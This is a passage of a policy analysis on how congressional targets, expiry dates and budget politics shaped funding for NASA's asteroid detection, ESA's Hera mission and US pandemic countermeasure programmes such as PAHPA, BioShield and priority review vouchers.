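The Apophis alarm drew attention to a legislative proposal that already existed, much as Birkland found with earthquakes. Rohrabacher had introduced the first version of the law on June 9, 2004, six months before the alarm. The House Committee on Science's *George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act* (2005) records that the first bill did not become law and that he tried again in March 2005. Advocates had already written to congressional leaders in an *Open Letter To Congress On Near Earth Objects* (2003),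 and NASA's own team had recommended a search for smaller objects that year.

The bill changed in one important way before it became law:

| | House committee's version, June 2005 | Law, December 30, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest objects covered | 100 m | 140 m |
| Goal | 90% within 15 years | 90% within 15 years |
| Money authorized for the survey | $20 million a year for two years | None |
| Reports to Congress | Every year for five years | One within a year, another in the fifth year |

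The new size limit of 140 m matched the 2003 team's recommendation. Even if Congress had appropriated all of the missing $40 million, the money would have paid for only about a sixth of the cheapest system that the team thought could meet that limit. The committee had approved the bill by voice vote, without amendments, at a meeting called mainly to discuss a different agency. Members had little reason to oppose the new duty, which was popular and cost little.

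Section 321 of the *National Aeronautics and Space Administration Authorization Act of 2005* required NASA's Administrator to "plan, develop, and implement" the survey. NASA also had to send Congress a comparison of ways to do it, a recommended option and a proposed budget. The section's text is preserved as a note in the U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs*.

The Brown Act settled a dispute over NASA's role by making the search for smaller objects its job, whether the telescopes were on the ground or in space. In October 2002, Edward Weiler, who ran the agency's space science, had told the House that it was too early to extend the search to these objects. He added that NASA should have no part in a ground-based search because it was mainly an agency for space missions. The act did not assign the job of deflecting an asteroid, and in 2008 Congress asked the White House science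 office to recommend an agency for that.

### How far the 140 m survey has got

NASA missed the 2020 deadline by a wide margin. Its Office of Inspector General has published two figures for 2014: *NASA’s Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards* (2014) gives 10%, and *Assessing NASA’s Strategy to Protect Earth from Hazardous Asteroids and Comets* gives 24%. The same office's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) puts the share at about 45% by April 2025. If progress was steady between those years, the survey was at 31% or 37% at the deadline, depending on which 2014 figure is right, and less than halfway to the target in either case.

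The search for near-Earth asteroids 140 m or larger is only about halfway to its 90% target. Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter* puts their number at around 25,000, of which astronomers have found fewer than half. At the end of 2025 they needed to find roughly 11,000 more to reach the target. ESA's NEO Coordination Centre's *Newsletter November 2026* (2026) gives a total of 42,832 for near-Earth asteroids of all sizes, but most of those are smaller than 140 m and don't count toward the target.

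The rest depends largely on NEO Surveyor, a telescope that NASA was still building in October 2026 (NASA, 2026). NASA plans to launch it in September 2027, though the formal schedule allows until 2028. It would then need to operate for 10 to 12 years to meet the target, so NASA would finish between about 2037 and 2040, 17 to 20 years late.

After the Act passed, the search still received $4 million a year through fiscal 2009, the same as before. In January 2010 the National Research Council reported that the administration hadn't requested money for the required survey and Congress hadn't appropriated any (Clark, 2010, *More funding needed to meet asteroid detection mandate*). The Act was only one of the reasons for the later increases.

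### What people did with the target

Although the Act came with no funding, it gave Congress a reason to call NASA to a hearing. In November 2007, a House subcommittee examined NASA's plans for complying with section 321 and its report on possible surveys (House Committee on Science and Technology, *Hearing Charter*, 2007).

In 2014 NASA's inspector general also used the 90% goal to assess the agency's progress. He found that a single official was managing a programme whose budget had grown tenfold in five years, to $40 million, and that it had no milestones for reaching the goal. He recommended a formal programme with a plan, a schedule and enough staff. The inspector general's office now says the audit gave NASA officials the justification they needed to open the Planetary Defense Coordination Office in 2016. The office is describing its own influence, but a finding that NASA would miss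 a legal goal is plausibly a strong argument inside the agency.

It didn't solve the staffing problem. In May 2025 one full-time civil servant was overseeing the new office, with help from one contractor.

A public target can also embarrass people who are making progress. The Japan Times covered the 2014 audit under the headline *NASA's hunt for dangerous asteroids faltering despite 10-fold budget hike* (2014). An appropriator could read that as a reason to give more money or to stop giving it.

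In this case Congress asked for more work. For fiscal 2022, appropriators in both chambers required a report on NASA's progress towards the 2005 goal. In the authorization it passed in August 2022, Congress noted that NASA had not met the goal, told it to prioritize NEO Surveyor and required annual reports until the catalogue is 90% complete. Scientists have also cited the missed goal. Amy Mainzer, who leads NEO Surveyor's science, told a House hearing that NASA had missed it because it lacked sensitive enough telescopes, and that hers would close the gap (Space Foundation's *From Detection to Deflection*).

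Nobody can say how much money these legal targets and duties brought in, because we can't observe what NASA's funding would have been without the Brown Act. The 140 m target also favours work that counts towards it. The National Research Council recommended watching for objects of 30 to 50 m, which can still destroy a city centre, but finding them does not count towards the target. Maintenance at older observatories is also neglected. In 2025 two observatories told the inspector general that overdue repairs were hurting both detection and follow-up.

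### PAHPA and its expiry dates

PAHPA grew out of failures of coordination. On September 11, 2001, some federal medical teams waited at staging areas while officials worked out where to send them, according to *Never Forget. Always Prepare* (2026), a history from ASPR, the office that now leads the federal medical response to emergencies. Hurricane Katrina exposed more weaknesses in 2005. Congress passed PAHPA the following year. The law created BARDA and put a new Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response, in the Department of Health and Human Services, in charge of the medical side of emergencies.

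Congress wrote many of PAHPA's authorizations to last about five years. It renewed them in 2013 and 2019, both times after they had expired. They expired again in September 2023, and more than three years later Congress still hadn't renewed them.

Most of the work continued anyway, because Congress kept funding the CDC's preparedness grants and the hospital programme. The assistant secretary's post also remained, and Holland & Knight (2026) listed a Senate hearing that July on a nominee to fill it. For fiscal 2027, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* still lists "public health and preparedness" among the work the committee's bill supports.

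Legal powers with an end date lapse more easily, because money alone can't keep them going. For example, in a separate 2016 law, Congress created a reward for drug companies that developed a countermeasure against a designated threat. A company could receive a voucher for faster government review of another drug, and it could sell the voucher to a competitor. The power to award new vouchers expired on October 1, 2023, at almost the same time as PAHPA's authorizations.

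The lapse may also discourage companies, an effect that doesn't appear in a budget. A new vaccine can take a decade to develop, and the government may be its only customer. A press release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026), attributes uncertainty among agencies, companies and their suppliers to the lapse. As a sponsor of the bill, Trahan has reason to stress the harm, and the release gives no figure for it.

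Congress has had chances to renew the law. The National Law Review's *Key Takeaways- Health-Related Provisions In the FY 2026 Minibus* (2026) explains that the fiscal 2026 spending package extended various other expired health programmes by one to five years. PAHPA evidently wasn't among them, because on November 24, 2026, Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican and physician, introduced a new bill to renew it. The bill covers the state and hospital programmes, countermeasures and the national stockpile. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before the new members take office in early January dies, so the sponsors had less than six weeks to get theirs passed.

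### Four differences in design

| | Brown Act | PAHPA |
|---|---|---|
| Countable target | 90% of NEOs of 140 m or more | No national figure, though grant recipients must complete set activities |
| Deadline | December 30, 2020 | None for preparedness as a whole |
| Named agency | NASA | An assistant secretary, with the CDC and others running large parts |
| Expiry date | None for the survey goal | About every five years for many authorizations |

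PAHPA's grants lost buying power both while the law was in force and after it lapsed, so the expiry date affected funding less than one might expect. According to Center Forward, Congress persistently appropriated less than PAHPA authorized. An expiry date is useful because it makes Congress review the law and gives supporters a bill to which they can attach improvements, but they must work every few years just to keep what they have. Supporters of the asteroid survey never had to renew their goal, and after NASA missed it they could ask for annual reports and a telescope.

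Responsibility is also easier to trace for asteroids than for pandemics. Congress questions NASA when the survey falls behind, but slow testing in an outbreak may be the fault of the CDC, the assistant secretary, a state health department or a private laboratory. Congress tried to fix this through PAHPA by putting one official in charge, but no single agency could do all the work.

The target and deadline probably mattered most for oversight. The inspector general could compare progress of 45% with the 90% target, whereas the GAO had no comparable figure for health departments. Congress could set a target for some of their work, such as the number of days a state needs to begin large-scale testing for a new virus. It would have to choose the measure carefully, because a score can mislead, as the Global Health Security Index did.

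Targets don't explain which field gets more money. PAHPA's programmes have always received far more than the asteroid search because outbreaks keep happening and the work costs more. A target can also be useful without being law. NASA got much closer to the 1998 goal, which it had set for itself, than to the one Congress imposed in 2005. The 1998 goal was easier because there were fewer than 1,000 objects to find, all of them large, and existing telescopes could see most of them. The 2005 goal, which covered objects down to 140 m, required a new telescope, and the law that set it provided no money for one.

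## How asteroid detection won a budget line inside NASA

In fiscal 2008, two years after the Brown Act set the 140 m target, NASA spent $3.3 million on finding near-Earth objects. In fiscal 2023 it spent $137.8 million on planetary defense, about 42 times as much, or roughly 30 times after inflation. Casey Dreier, the Planetary Society's chief of space policy, tried to explain the earlier part of this growth in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (2019) and later extended the analysis to 2023. The scientific case for the search had hardly changed since 2005, so he looked for political reasons. He argues that near misses and impacts led to laws and studies, but that money came when the search helped NASA pursue another goal it already had.

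His figures, in millions of dollars, show when the increases came:

| Fiscal year | White House request | Final budget | Part spent on DART |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 4.1 | 3.3 | – |
| 2009 | 3.7 | 3.7 | – |
| 2010 | 3.8 | 5.8 | – |
| 2011 | 20.8 | 7.8 | – |
| 2012 | 20.4 | 20.4 | – |
| 2013 | 20.5 | 20.5 | – |
| 2014 | 40.5 | 40.5 | – |
| 2015 | 40 | 40 | – |
| 2016 | 50 | 50 | 6.4 |
| 2017 | 50 | 60 | 16.1 |
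| 2018 | 50 | 76 | 41 |
| 2019 | 150 | 157 | 98 |

After 2014, most of the new money for planetary defense went to spacecraft, so the total budget grew much faster than funding for the search. DART, the spacecraft that hit an asteroid in 2022, took up more than 60% of the 2019 budget. NASA's Office of Inspector General puts the budget of the programme that pays for ground-based searches and orbit calculations at $41 million in fiscal 2025. That is almost exactly what it had in 2014, although prices rose by about 36% over that period.

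### Asteroids as a destination for astronauts

In 2009 the Obama administration asked a committee to review Constellation, NASA's late and over-budget programme to return astronauts to the Moon. The committee called the programme unsustainable and suggested a "flexible path", on which astronauts might visit a near-Earth asteroid before going further. In February 2010 the White House's fiscal 2011 budget request proposed cancelling Constellation and raising funding for the asteroid search from $3.8 million to $20.8 million. NASA justified the increase partly by saying that the asteroids it found "may be destinations and resources for our exploration of the solar system". Later that year, President Obama told NASA to send astronauts to an asteroid by 2025.

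The asteroid search got only $7.8 million in fiscal 2011, probably because Congress never passed a regular NASA bill for that year and funded the agency through a full-year continuing resolution. The search received the full $20.4 million a year late, in fiscal 2012.

For fiscal 2014, the White House asked to double the search budget again, to about $40 million. By then its plan for the astronauts had changed to the Asteroid Redirect Mission, in which a robotic spacecraft would move a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon and a crew would visit it there. NASA first had to find a suitable asteroid, and it told Congress that the larger search would help. The spacecraft could move at most about 1,000 tons, an asteroid roughly 10 m across. Asteroids that small don't count towards the Brown Act's target, but the same telescopes search for them and for the larger ones that do.

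The extra money mostly bought things that planetary defense needed with or without an astronaut programme. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General, ten awards made up two-thirds of the asteroid detection programme's spending in fiscal 2013. They included $3.5 million for radar observations at Arecibo in Puerto Rico, $1.75 million for a second Pan-STARRS survey telescope in Hawaii, $1.6 million for the Catalina Sky Survey in Arizona and $1.4 million for ATLAS, a set of telescopes designed to warn of approaching objects.

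The search also kept its funding after the astronaut plans ended. In its fiscal 2018 request, the Trump administration proposed ending the Asteroid Redirect Mission but still asked for $50 million for planetary defense. NASA closed the mission down, and the administration shifted its plans for astronauts back to the Moon. Spending on the search fell from about $44 million in 2017 to $35 million in 2018, then rose to $59 million in 2019. Human spaceflight may explain why the search got a larger budget, but not why it kept one. It most likely did so because agencies and appropriators usually start from last year's figure.

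### Was it the 2010 report instead?

The timing of a National Research Council report suggests a different explanation from Dreier's. The council released *Defending Planet Earth*, which Congress had requested in 2008, on January 22, 2010, about ten days before the White House published its fiscal 2011 request. The main message of the National Academies' press release for the study, *Report Examines Options for Detecting and Countering Near-Earth Objects* (2010), was that the $4 million NASA was spending each year was too little to meet the Brown Act's target.

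The committee described what three larger budgets could buy. It called the levels "somewhat arbitrary" and warned that its cost estimates were crude.

| Yearly budget | What it would pay for | 140 m target |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Existing surveys ($4 million), radar at two sites ($4 million) and research ($2 million) | Never met |
| $50 million | The same, plus support for a large ground-based telescope | Met by 2030 |
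| $250 million | The same, plus a backup survey and a test of deflection in space | Met, with some insurance |

The National Research Council thought the $50 million level would be needed for about four years and the $250 million level for somewhat less than ten.

The date makes it less likely that the report affected the budget, because the White House has normally settled its figures by late January. But the committee had already reached the same conclusion about the $4 million in a 2009 interim report, and NASA cited the Council's work in its request, so officials knew the committee's view in time to act on it.

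We can't settle the question from the sums. The $20.8 million request falls between the first two levels and would not have been enough to finish the committee's plan by 2030. The $50 million request for fiscal 2016 matches the middle level, but some of it went to DART, which belongs in the $250 million programme.

A better argument for Dreier's view is that NASA had already received nearly the same advice. Its own team had shown in 2003 that a search for 140 m objects would repay its cost, and Congress had required that search by law in 2005, but neither led to a large budget increase. In 2010 NASA had another expert report and also a plan to send astronauts to an asteroid. The administration had changed too, and the search deadline was only ten years away, so these differences could also have contributed to the increase. The Council's report probably helped officials justify an increase,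 and the astronaut plan gave NASA's leaders a reason to want one.

### Why Chelyabinsk made so little difference

Dreier points out that the White House had already settled its request for the 2014 increase when the asteroid exploded over Chelyabinsk on February 15, 2013, so the explosion did not prompt the request. It might have made approval easier, since Congress voted on the money the following January, but this is doubtful because Congress had also granted the full requests for 2012 and 2013.

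The next request, for fiscal 2015, is a better test because the White House prepared it entirely after Chelyabinsk. It was for $40 million, slightly less than the year before.

The explosion did affect policy. SpacePolicyOnline's *Asteroid Hunting Space Telescope Finally Gets a Break* describes a surge of interest in the White House and Congress, and the Obama and Trump administrations both later published national plans for dealing with near-Earth objects. Earlier scares had likewise led to studies, bills or laws but no large increase in the search budget.

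An outbreak on American soil brings emergency money within weeks. The Chelyabinsk meteor created no comparable expense for Congress, because the damage happened in Russia within seconds and nobody in the United States needed treatment or a vaccine.

### A new mission for a Maryland laboratory

The idea behind DART predated its American funding. In the early 2000s the European Space Agency (ESA) studied Don Quijote, a mission in which one spacecraft would strike an asteroid and another would measure the effect, but it couldn't fund both spacecraft. The National Research Council's committee then recommended this kind of test as the first priority for any space mission on deflection, as quoted in ESA's *The story so far*. NASA and ESA later divided the work so that NASA would build DART to hit the small moon of the asteroid Didymos and ESA would build the observing spacecraft.

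Congress gave the asteroid programme $10 million more than the White House requested for fiscal 2017 and $26 million more for 2018. Some of this money went to DART before NASA had formally proposed the mission. Dreier thinks this was probably because the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland managed DART. The laboratory was finishing the Parker Solar Probe, which studies the Sun, and had no other planetary mission of its own lined up, so DART would give its engineers work.

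Dreier infers this from timing and presents it as an inference. He cites no letter or statement in which a member of Congress gives the laboratory's workload as the reason. His table also shows $6.4 million for DART in fiscal 2016, when the total equaled the White House's request, so NASA was already paying for early work on the mission before Congress added anything.

DART was also cheap and quick by NASA's standards, and it won allies at other NASA centres by giving them a chance to test new equipment in space. Dreier, who interviewed NASA's then head of science, Thomas Zurbuchen, adds that the mission suited the new leadership's view of what NASA owed the public. NASA requested $90 million for DART in fiscal 2019, SpaceNews reported. That request is the main reason the planetary defense budget tripled.

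### The telescope that couldn't win as science

By then the programme had also moved within the budget. It had been a small item in an account for planetary research. For fiscal 2018, according to Dreier (2019), NASA renamed it Planetary Defense and made it a main line of the Planetary Science Division, alongside Mars Exploration. The new line included money for a series of spacecraft, so that when spending on one fell, the money could go to the next. Under NASA's 2019 plans, DART's share would drop from $98 million that year to about $9 million in 2022, while the line would stay near $150 million.

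NEO Surveyor needed a budget line for asteroid detection because it had no other source of funding. Astronomer Amy Mainzer, then at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, proposed the telescope in 2011 under the name NEOCam. She entered it in NASA's Discovery competition, in which scientists propose missions costing about $500 million to $1 billion and NASA picks those with the best science.

NEOCam would produce some good science, but its main purpose was to find dangerous objects. Some scientists didn't count that search as science, and the National Academies' once-a-decade priority rankings, which guide NASA's choices, had traditionally left it out. By contrast, six in ten Americans said in a 2023 Pew survey that monitoring asteroids should be a top priority for NASA.

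NEOCam reached the final round, but in January 2017 NASA chose two other asteroid missions, Lucy and Psyche. Both study asteroids for clues to how the planets formed. NASA gave NEOCam small sums to continue its concept study, known as Phase A, but didn't approve it to move on to design.

In 2019, NASA's Administrator, Jim Bridenstine, endorsed a space telescope to find asteroids at a planetary defense conference and mentioned that members of Congress asked him about it at hearings. The National Academies then published its study of infrared and visible telescopes. The study's committee agreed that the telescope wasn't primarily a science mission, and concluded that NASA should therefore fund it separately from science missions.

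Zurbuchen soon announced that NASA would build the telescope if Congress paid for it. He put the cost at $500 million to $600 million. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA's New NEO Mission Will Substantially Reduce Time to Find Hazardous Asteroids* reports that he conceded he had been among those who opposed the mission because it wasn't science.

Having its own budget line didn't guarantee planetary defense enough money. Congress provided $35.6 million for the telescope in fiscal 2020 but didn't raise the planetary defense total to cover it, so the telescope competed for funds with DART and the ground-based search. In fiscal 2021 NASA gave the project less than it had asked for, which delayed it. In September 2020 the inspector general recommended that NASA ask Congress for the money to finish the 140 m survey, and NASA agreed.

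NASA finally approved preliminary design of the telescope in June 2021 and planned to request $811.2 million for it over five years. Lindley Johnson, who ran the agency's planetary defense work, called this "the best position we've ever been in". When NASA committed to building the telescope in November 2022, the estimated cost had reached $1.6 billion, partly because of further budget disputes.

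Dreier's explanation fits NEOCam's failures well, since a mission designed for public safety lost as long as it had to compete as science. It fits the approval less well. The telescope didn't help astronauts, and NASA's scientists had turned it down, but it offered a way to meet the Brown Act's target, which Congress was raising with Bridenstine. So the law seems to have mattered, but only once NASA had a place in its budget for a mission whose purpose was to comply with it.

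### What the 2014 audit changed

Before its first large budget increase, NASA's asteroid programme paid for fewer than 20 projects. By fiscal 2013, the one official who ran it oversaw 64 grants, contracts and other awards. He reviewed the proposals, recommended the winners and monitored their work. He told auditors that nobody had ever overruled one of his recommendations. The inspector general found no fraud but thought the arrangement made it more likely.

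The auditors also found some questionable spending. In July 2013 NASA awarded $6.5 million over five years to LINEAR, a survey run by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, even though LINEAR was finding far fewer objects than before. Part of the money was for testing a military telescope that would move to Australia in 2015, and NASA had no agreement to use it there. In three cases the auditors thought NASA should have used a contract instead of a grant, which would have let it demand specific results. The official replied that contracts took more paperwork than he could manage alone. He estimated the programme needed at least four to six full-time staff.

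NASA accepted all five of the audit's recommendations and later opened the Planetary Defense Coordination Office. Dreier has dated the office to 2019, but both the inspector general and SpacePolicyOnline give 2016. The date matters for his argument because an office opened in 2016 existed before Congress began adding money for DART, so it could have helped to win that money rather than being a product of it.

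The office made NASA's work more orderly. In 2014 the agency had no formal agreements on asteroids with other parts of the federal government. It has since signed them with the Space Force, the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and the Federal Emergency Management Agency. Its rules also require it to notify the White House, Congress and other agencies if an object more than 10 m across has at least a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. NASA applied this rule in January 2025, when the estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would strike in 2032 passed 1%. Further observations in February reduced the estimate to almost zero.

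Staffing improved less. Since 2016 the office has averaged the equivalent of about 4.5 full-time employees, spread over seven or eight people who mostly work there part-time. Two internal reviews in 2023 concluded that this wasn't enough. NASA never released one of them because its authors expected objections from the agency's leadership, and neither led to changes.

The audit's effect on the budget was probably small. The fiscal 2016 request, the first the White House prepared after the audit, was $10 million higher than the one before. But $6.4 million of that year's budget went to DART, leaving only about $3.6 million more for the search.

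### How far the explanation can be trusted

Dreier works for an organisation that lobbies for planetary defense, so he has a stake in the subject. His main conclusion isn't especially flattering to lobbyists, though, since he finds that the laws they campaigned for brought little money. He also credits "champions" inside NASA and Congress. This is plausible for Bridenstine but hard to test, because nearly every successful programme has someone who supported it.

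A bigger weakness is that he studies only one agency and a few budget increases. NASA has so many goals that almost any increase will coincide with one of them. Budget documents also record the reasons NASA thought would persuade Congress, which may not be the reasons it wanted the money. His case would be stronger if planetary defense also failed to win funding when it did nothing for an agency's other programmes. NEOCam's losses are one example, and Europe is another.

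### Why Europe said no in 2016 and yes in 2019

ESA's half of the joint test was the Asteroid Impact Mission (AIM), a spacecraft that would observe DART's collision from nearby. ESA's member governments choose which of its optional programmes to fund, and a programme needs enough pledges to go ahead. ESA sought about €250 million for AIM when their ministers met in Lucerne, Switzerland, in December 2016.

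AIM failed because Germany withdrew its funding, despite a letter of support from 100 scientists the month before. In *AIM misses the funding target, for now*, Foust reports the account of Jan Wörner, ESA's director general. ESA needed about €60 million from Germany, which initially offered €35 million. Smaller countries, including Luxembourg and Romania, also offered money, but the total was still too low. Germany then took back its €35 million to help pay for other programmes. According to ESA's own history, pledges had reached more than 70% of the amount required.

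The same ministers extended Europe's part in the International Space Station and gave extra money to ExoMars, a Mars programme. Two days later, Wörner blamed difficult bargaining and "a focus on direct applications and short-term return" in a post on ESA's blog. This is close to what we would expect from Dreier's argument, since governments funded programmes they were already committed to over a mission whose benefit was safety at some unknown date.

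NASA carried on with DART, and ESA designed a replacement for AIM called Hera, which would arrive a few years after the collision and study the results. This removed the tight launch deadline that had been one of the objections to AIM. ESA also changed how it promoted the mission. Wörner told SpaceNews in 2018 that governments had received the AIM proposal only about two months before they had to decide, but would get the Hera proposal almost a year ahead, after a long effort to make politicians aware of the danger.

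Hera was also more useful to ESA's other programmes. ESA made it part of a wider Space Safety programme that covered solar storms and orbital debris. In a presentation to other space agencies, ESA (2017) pointed out that a spacecraft able to navigate around an unfamiliar asteroid could share equipment and software with one that repairs satellites or removes debris. Supporters started a public campaign for Hera in Berlin shortly before the ministers met (Space Daily, *Campaign launched to support Hera asteroid mission*, 2019).

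Ministers approved Hera in Seville, Spain, in November 2019. Better preparation may have helped, but so may a larger budget. In 2016 governments provided €10.3 billion of the roughly €11 billion that ESA wanted, a shortfall of about 6%, so ESA could not fully fund every programme. In 2019 it asked for €12.5 billion over three years and got €12.45 billion, which SpaceNews reported was enough for every programme it had proposed. Germany, whose withdrawal had ended AIM, became ESA's largest contributor that year, with 22.9% of the total, according to DLR's *ESA Council Meeting at Ministerial Level* (2019).

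The generous budget is the simplest explanation for Hera's approval, since ministers turned nothing down that year. The new schedule, the earlier proposal and the links to other programmes probably made it easier for governments to agree, but they all changed at once. AIM's rejection is therefore better evidence for Dreier's argument than Hera's approval is.

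## Financial arrangements meant to make pandemic money last

Funding for a mission like Hera ends with the mission, but a vaccine stockpile needs new doses for as long as it exists. Since 2004 the US government has tried several ways to keep firms making products that may never be used, and it has joined other governments in a fund for poorer countries.

| Arrangement | Who pays, and when | What releases the money | Where it broke |
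|---|---|---|---|
| Project BioShield | Federal government, mostly on delivery | A recognised threat and a promising product | Congress moved much of the fund elsewhere |
| BARDA development contracts | Federal government, as the work proceeds | Agreed development work | Nobody has to buy the finished product |
| Strategic National Stockpile | Federal government, every year | Doses that expire or get used | Its budget grew more slowly than its list of products |
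| Priority review vouchers | Another drug company, when it buys the voucher | Approval of a countermeasure | The power to award them expired |
| Pandemic Fund | Donor governments and foundations | Rounds of grant applications | Donors have to pledge again and again |

### A buyer promised in advance

After the 2001 attacks, drug companies argued that a treatment for the effects of biological, chemical or nuclear weapons could cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, with little prospect of sales. President Bush proposed Project BioShield in 2003 to create a buyer, and Congress passed it in 2004.

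*The Project BioShield Act*, from the Congressional Research Service, describes how a purchase works. The Department of Homeland Security must first find that an agent such as anthrax poses a material threat to the country. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) must then conclude that a product is likely to qualify for approval within ten years. According to the government summary *Project BioShield Funding*, the President also had to approve the spending, a task Bush delegated to his budget director. HHS could then sign a contract that fixed the price and number of doses long before the firm could deliver any.

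Congress had already provided the money, in an advance appropriation of $5.593 billion for fiscal 2004 to 2013. HHS could commit $3.418 billion in the first five years and whatever was left in the next five (Congressional Research Service, 2006). At first, firms received nothing until they delivered a finished product. Congress later let HHS pay up to half of a contract's value before delivery, as a firm reached agreed milestones.

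### What the promise is worth to a firm

Suppose a firm would have to spend $200 million developing a vaccine that has a 40% chance of working. Without a guaranteed buyer, the firm can sell the vaccine only if an outbreak or attack occurs. There is a 5% chance of that, and the firm would then make $1 billion after production costs. With a guarantee, the government pays $800 million for doses that cost $200 million to make, which leaves the firm $600 million.

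The numbers are invented, but they show how the expected profit (the average over all outcomes, weighted by their chances) depends on the contract:

| Situation | Calculation, in millions of dollars | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| No guaranteed buyer | 0.4 × 0.05 × 1,000 − 200 | −180 |
| Guaranteed purchase | 0.4 × 600 − 200 | 40 |
| Guaranteed purchase, but a 25% chance that the money disappears first | 0.4 × 0.75 × 600 − 200 | −20 |
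| Guaranteed purchase, with $100 million of the price paid at early milestones | 0.4 × 600 + 0.6 × 100 − 200 | 100 |

The last three rows leave out sales during an outbreak, because the government would already hold the doses.

In this example, the guarantee makes the vaccine worth developing only if the firm is at least 83% sure that the government will still have the money when the vaccine is ready. A yearly budget can't offer that assurance, which is the main argument for an advance appropriation.

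Delay also reduces the guarantee's value to the firm. If the purchase comes five years after the firm's spending, and the firm could earn 10% a year elsewhere, the $600 million is worth only about $373 million at the start. The firm then has an expected loss of about $51 million, even with the guarantee. If the buyer pays $100 million of the price at the start, whether or not the vaccine later works, the firm has an expected gain of about $24 million. A small company with no other products may need the early payments to stay in business.

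### How the ten-year fund shrank

HHS awarded the first BioShield contract in November 2004 to VaxGen, which agreed to supply 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine within three years for $879 million. VaxGen missed a milestone, and HHS ended the contract in December 2006. The company kept about $2 million, which it had spent on government-required security upgrades. Payment on delivery had protected taxpayers, but after two years the country still had no new anthrax vaccine.

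HHS eventually spent about $3.3 billion of the fund on 12 products. Congress cancelled or redirected the remaining $2.3 billion, or 41% of the original sum. It cancelled only $25 million and moved the rest to other programs, including about $1.8 billion to BARDA's development contracts, $304 million to basic research at NIAID and $137 million to pandemic flu work.

Most of the money still went to preparedness, but firms could no longer count on it as a reserve for purchases. HHS had made the money easier to divert by committing an average of $330 million a year, when Congress had planned for about $560 million. That left a large unspent balance, which is tempting to appropriators who need money for something else.

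When the fund ended, Congress returned BioShield to yearly appropriations and gave it $255 million for fiscal 2014. That was slightly more than the White House had requested but well below the average of $560 million a year that a 2013 law had authorized. Developers objected that a multi-year fund made it easier to attract investors and to justify countermeasure projects to their own managers. The Congressional Research Service pointed out, however, that NASA and the Defense Department manage long, complex purchases with yearly appropriations. It also warned that the longer an advance appropriation lasts, the more chances Congress has to take money out of it.

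Congress kept one useful feature of the old fund by setting no deadline for HHS to spend the 2014 money. HHS can't predict when a product will be ready to buy, and a deadline could force it to either waste the money or lose it.

Yearly funding has since been higher than the developers feared. The Senate Appropriations Committee lists $850 million for BioShield in fiscal 2026, more than twice the 2014 amount even after adjusting for inflation. But a firm deciding in 2014 whether to start developing a vaccine couldn't have known that funding would grow.

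### BARDA's successes and the stockpile's bills

BioShield could buy a product that was nearly ready, but many candidates never reached that stage. BARDA's development contracts pay firms for specific work on products at earlier stages, such as clinical trials or factory improvements. Firms are paid even if the product fails, so the government carries most of the risk. Congress funded BARDA's work on weapons threats from the BioShield reserve until 2014, when it gave this work a separate $415 million.

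ASPR, the HHS office that runs both BARDA and the stockpile, counts 110 approvals, licences and clearances for BARDA-supported products by March 2026, up from 86 in January 2024 (*Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget*, 2026).

Approval of a product doesn't guarantee funding for later doses. BioShield usually makes the initial purchase, and the Strategic National Stockpile is then supposed to replace expired doses from its yearly budget. The legal blog Inside Government Contracts (2018) reported that the head of ASPR called this stage a second "valley of death", where a finished product could lose its funding just as an unfinished one can.

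The handover has gone slowly. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2024) projected that 13 products would move from BioShield to the stockpile's budget by fiscal 2027. Two moved in fiscal 2025, and ASPR now expects up to 11 more to move by 2029. Center Forward, which claimed that BARDA had already moved 13 products into the stockpile, therefore seems to have counted planned transfers as completed ones.

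Each transfer adds to the stockpile's costs. ASPR estimates that replacing these 13 products would cost $126 million in fiscal 2025 and $947 million in 2029. The whole stockpile received about $1 billion in 2026. If funding stayed at that level, the 13 products would use up nearly all of it in 2029, leaving little for the antibiotics, flu drugs and chemical antidotes that the stockpile also has to replace. These estimates are uncertain because the yearly costs in ASPR's table add up to $2.8 billion, while its text gives $854 million for the transfers and replacements without explaining the difference.

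The more products BARDA brings to approval, the more money the stockpile needs, but Congress sets the two budgets separately. The law requires ASPR to estimate each product's lifetime cost but doesn't require Congress to provide the money. ASPR warns that products without other customers may disappear from the market if the stockpile can't buy them.

### A reward that needed no appropriation

Priority review vouchers were meant to reward developers without using budget money. The U.S. Code's *Priority review to encourage treatments for agents that present national security threats* defines priority review as a decision by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within six months. A standard review takes about ten months. A company that won approval for a countermeasure received a voucher, which it could sell to a firm with a more profitable drug. The buyer could then start selling that drug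 about four months sooner. Four months of sales are worth about $330 million for a drug that earns $1 billion a year.

The buyer pays for the voucher and owes the FDA a fee when using it. A less visible burden is that FDA staff have to work faster on a drug that may have no special medical importance, which can take time away from other reviews.

Vouchers also lose value as they become more common, as the FDA's commissioner acknowledged at the time of PAHPA's second renewal, according to Inside Government Contracts. One sold for $350 million in 2015, but prices later fell to around $100 million. A voucher is therefore a helpful addition to a purchase contract but a poor substitute for one. In the example above, a $100 million voucher would add $40 million to the firm's expected profit, but without a guaranteed buyer the firm would still expect to lose $140 million.

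The countermeasure voucher expired because its renewal depended on PAHPA. Axios (2023) reported in July that House Republicans were refusing to add any FDA provisions to their version of that bill. Taylor Sexton, who led the Medical Countermeasures Coalition, an industry group, defended the voucher as "a catalyst for innovation and preparedness". The evidence for this was already disputed, and Endpoints News' *GAO report raises questions about reauthorizing two PRV programs* had covered the auditors' doubts before the deadline. The FDA says companies can still use the vouchers they already have.

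By contrast, Congress extended a similar voucher for rare childhood diseases to September 30, 2029, and asked the GAO to study whether it works, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. Part of the reason may be that parents of sick children are a more sympathetic lobby than makers of anthrax drugs.

### Did the anthrax vaccine's maker capture the system?

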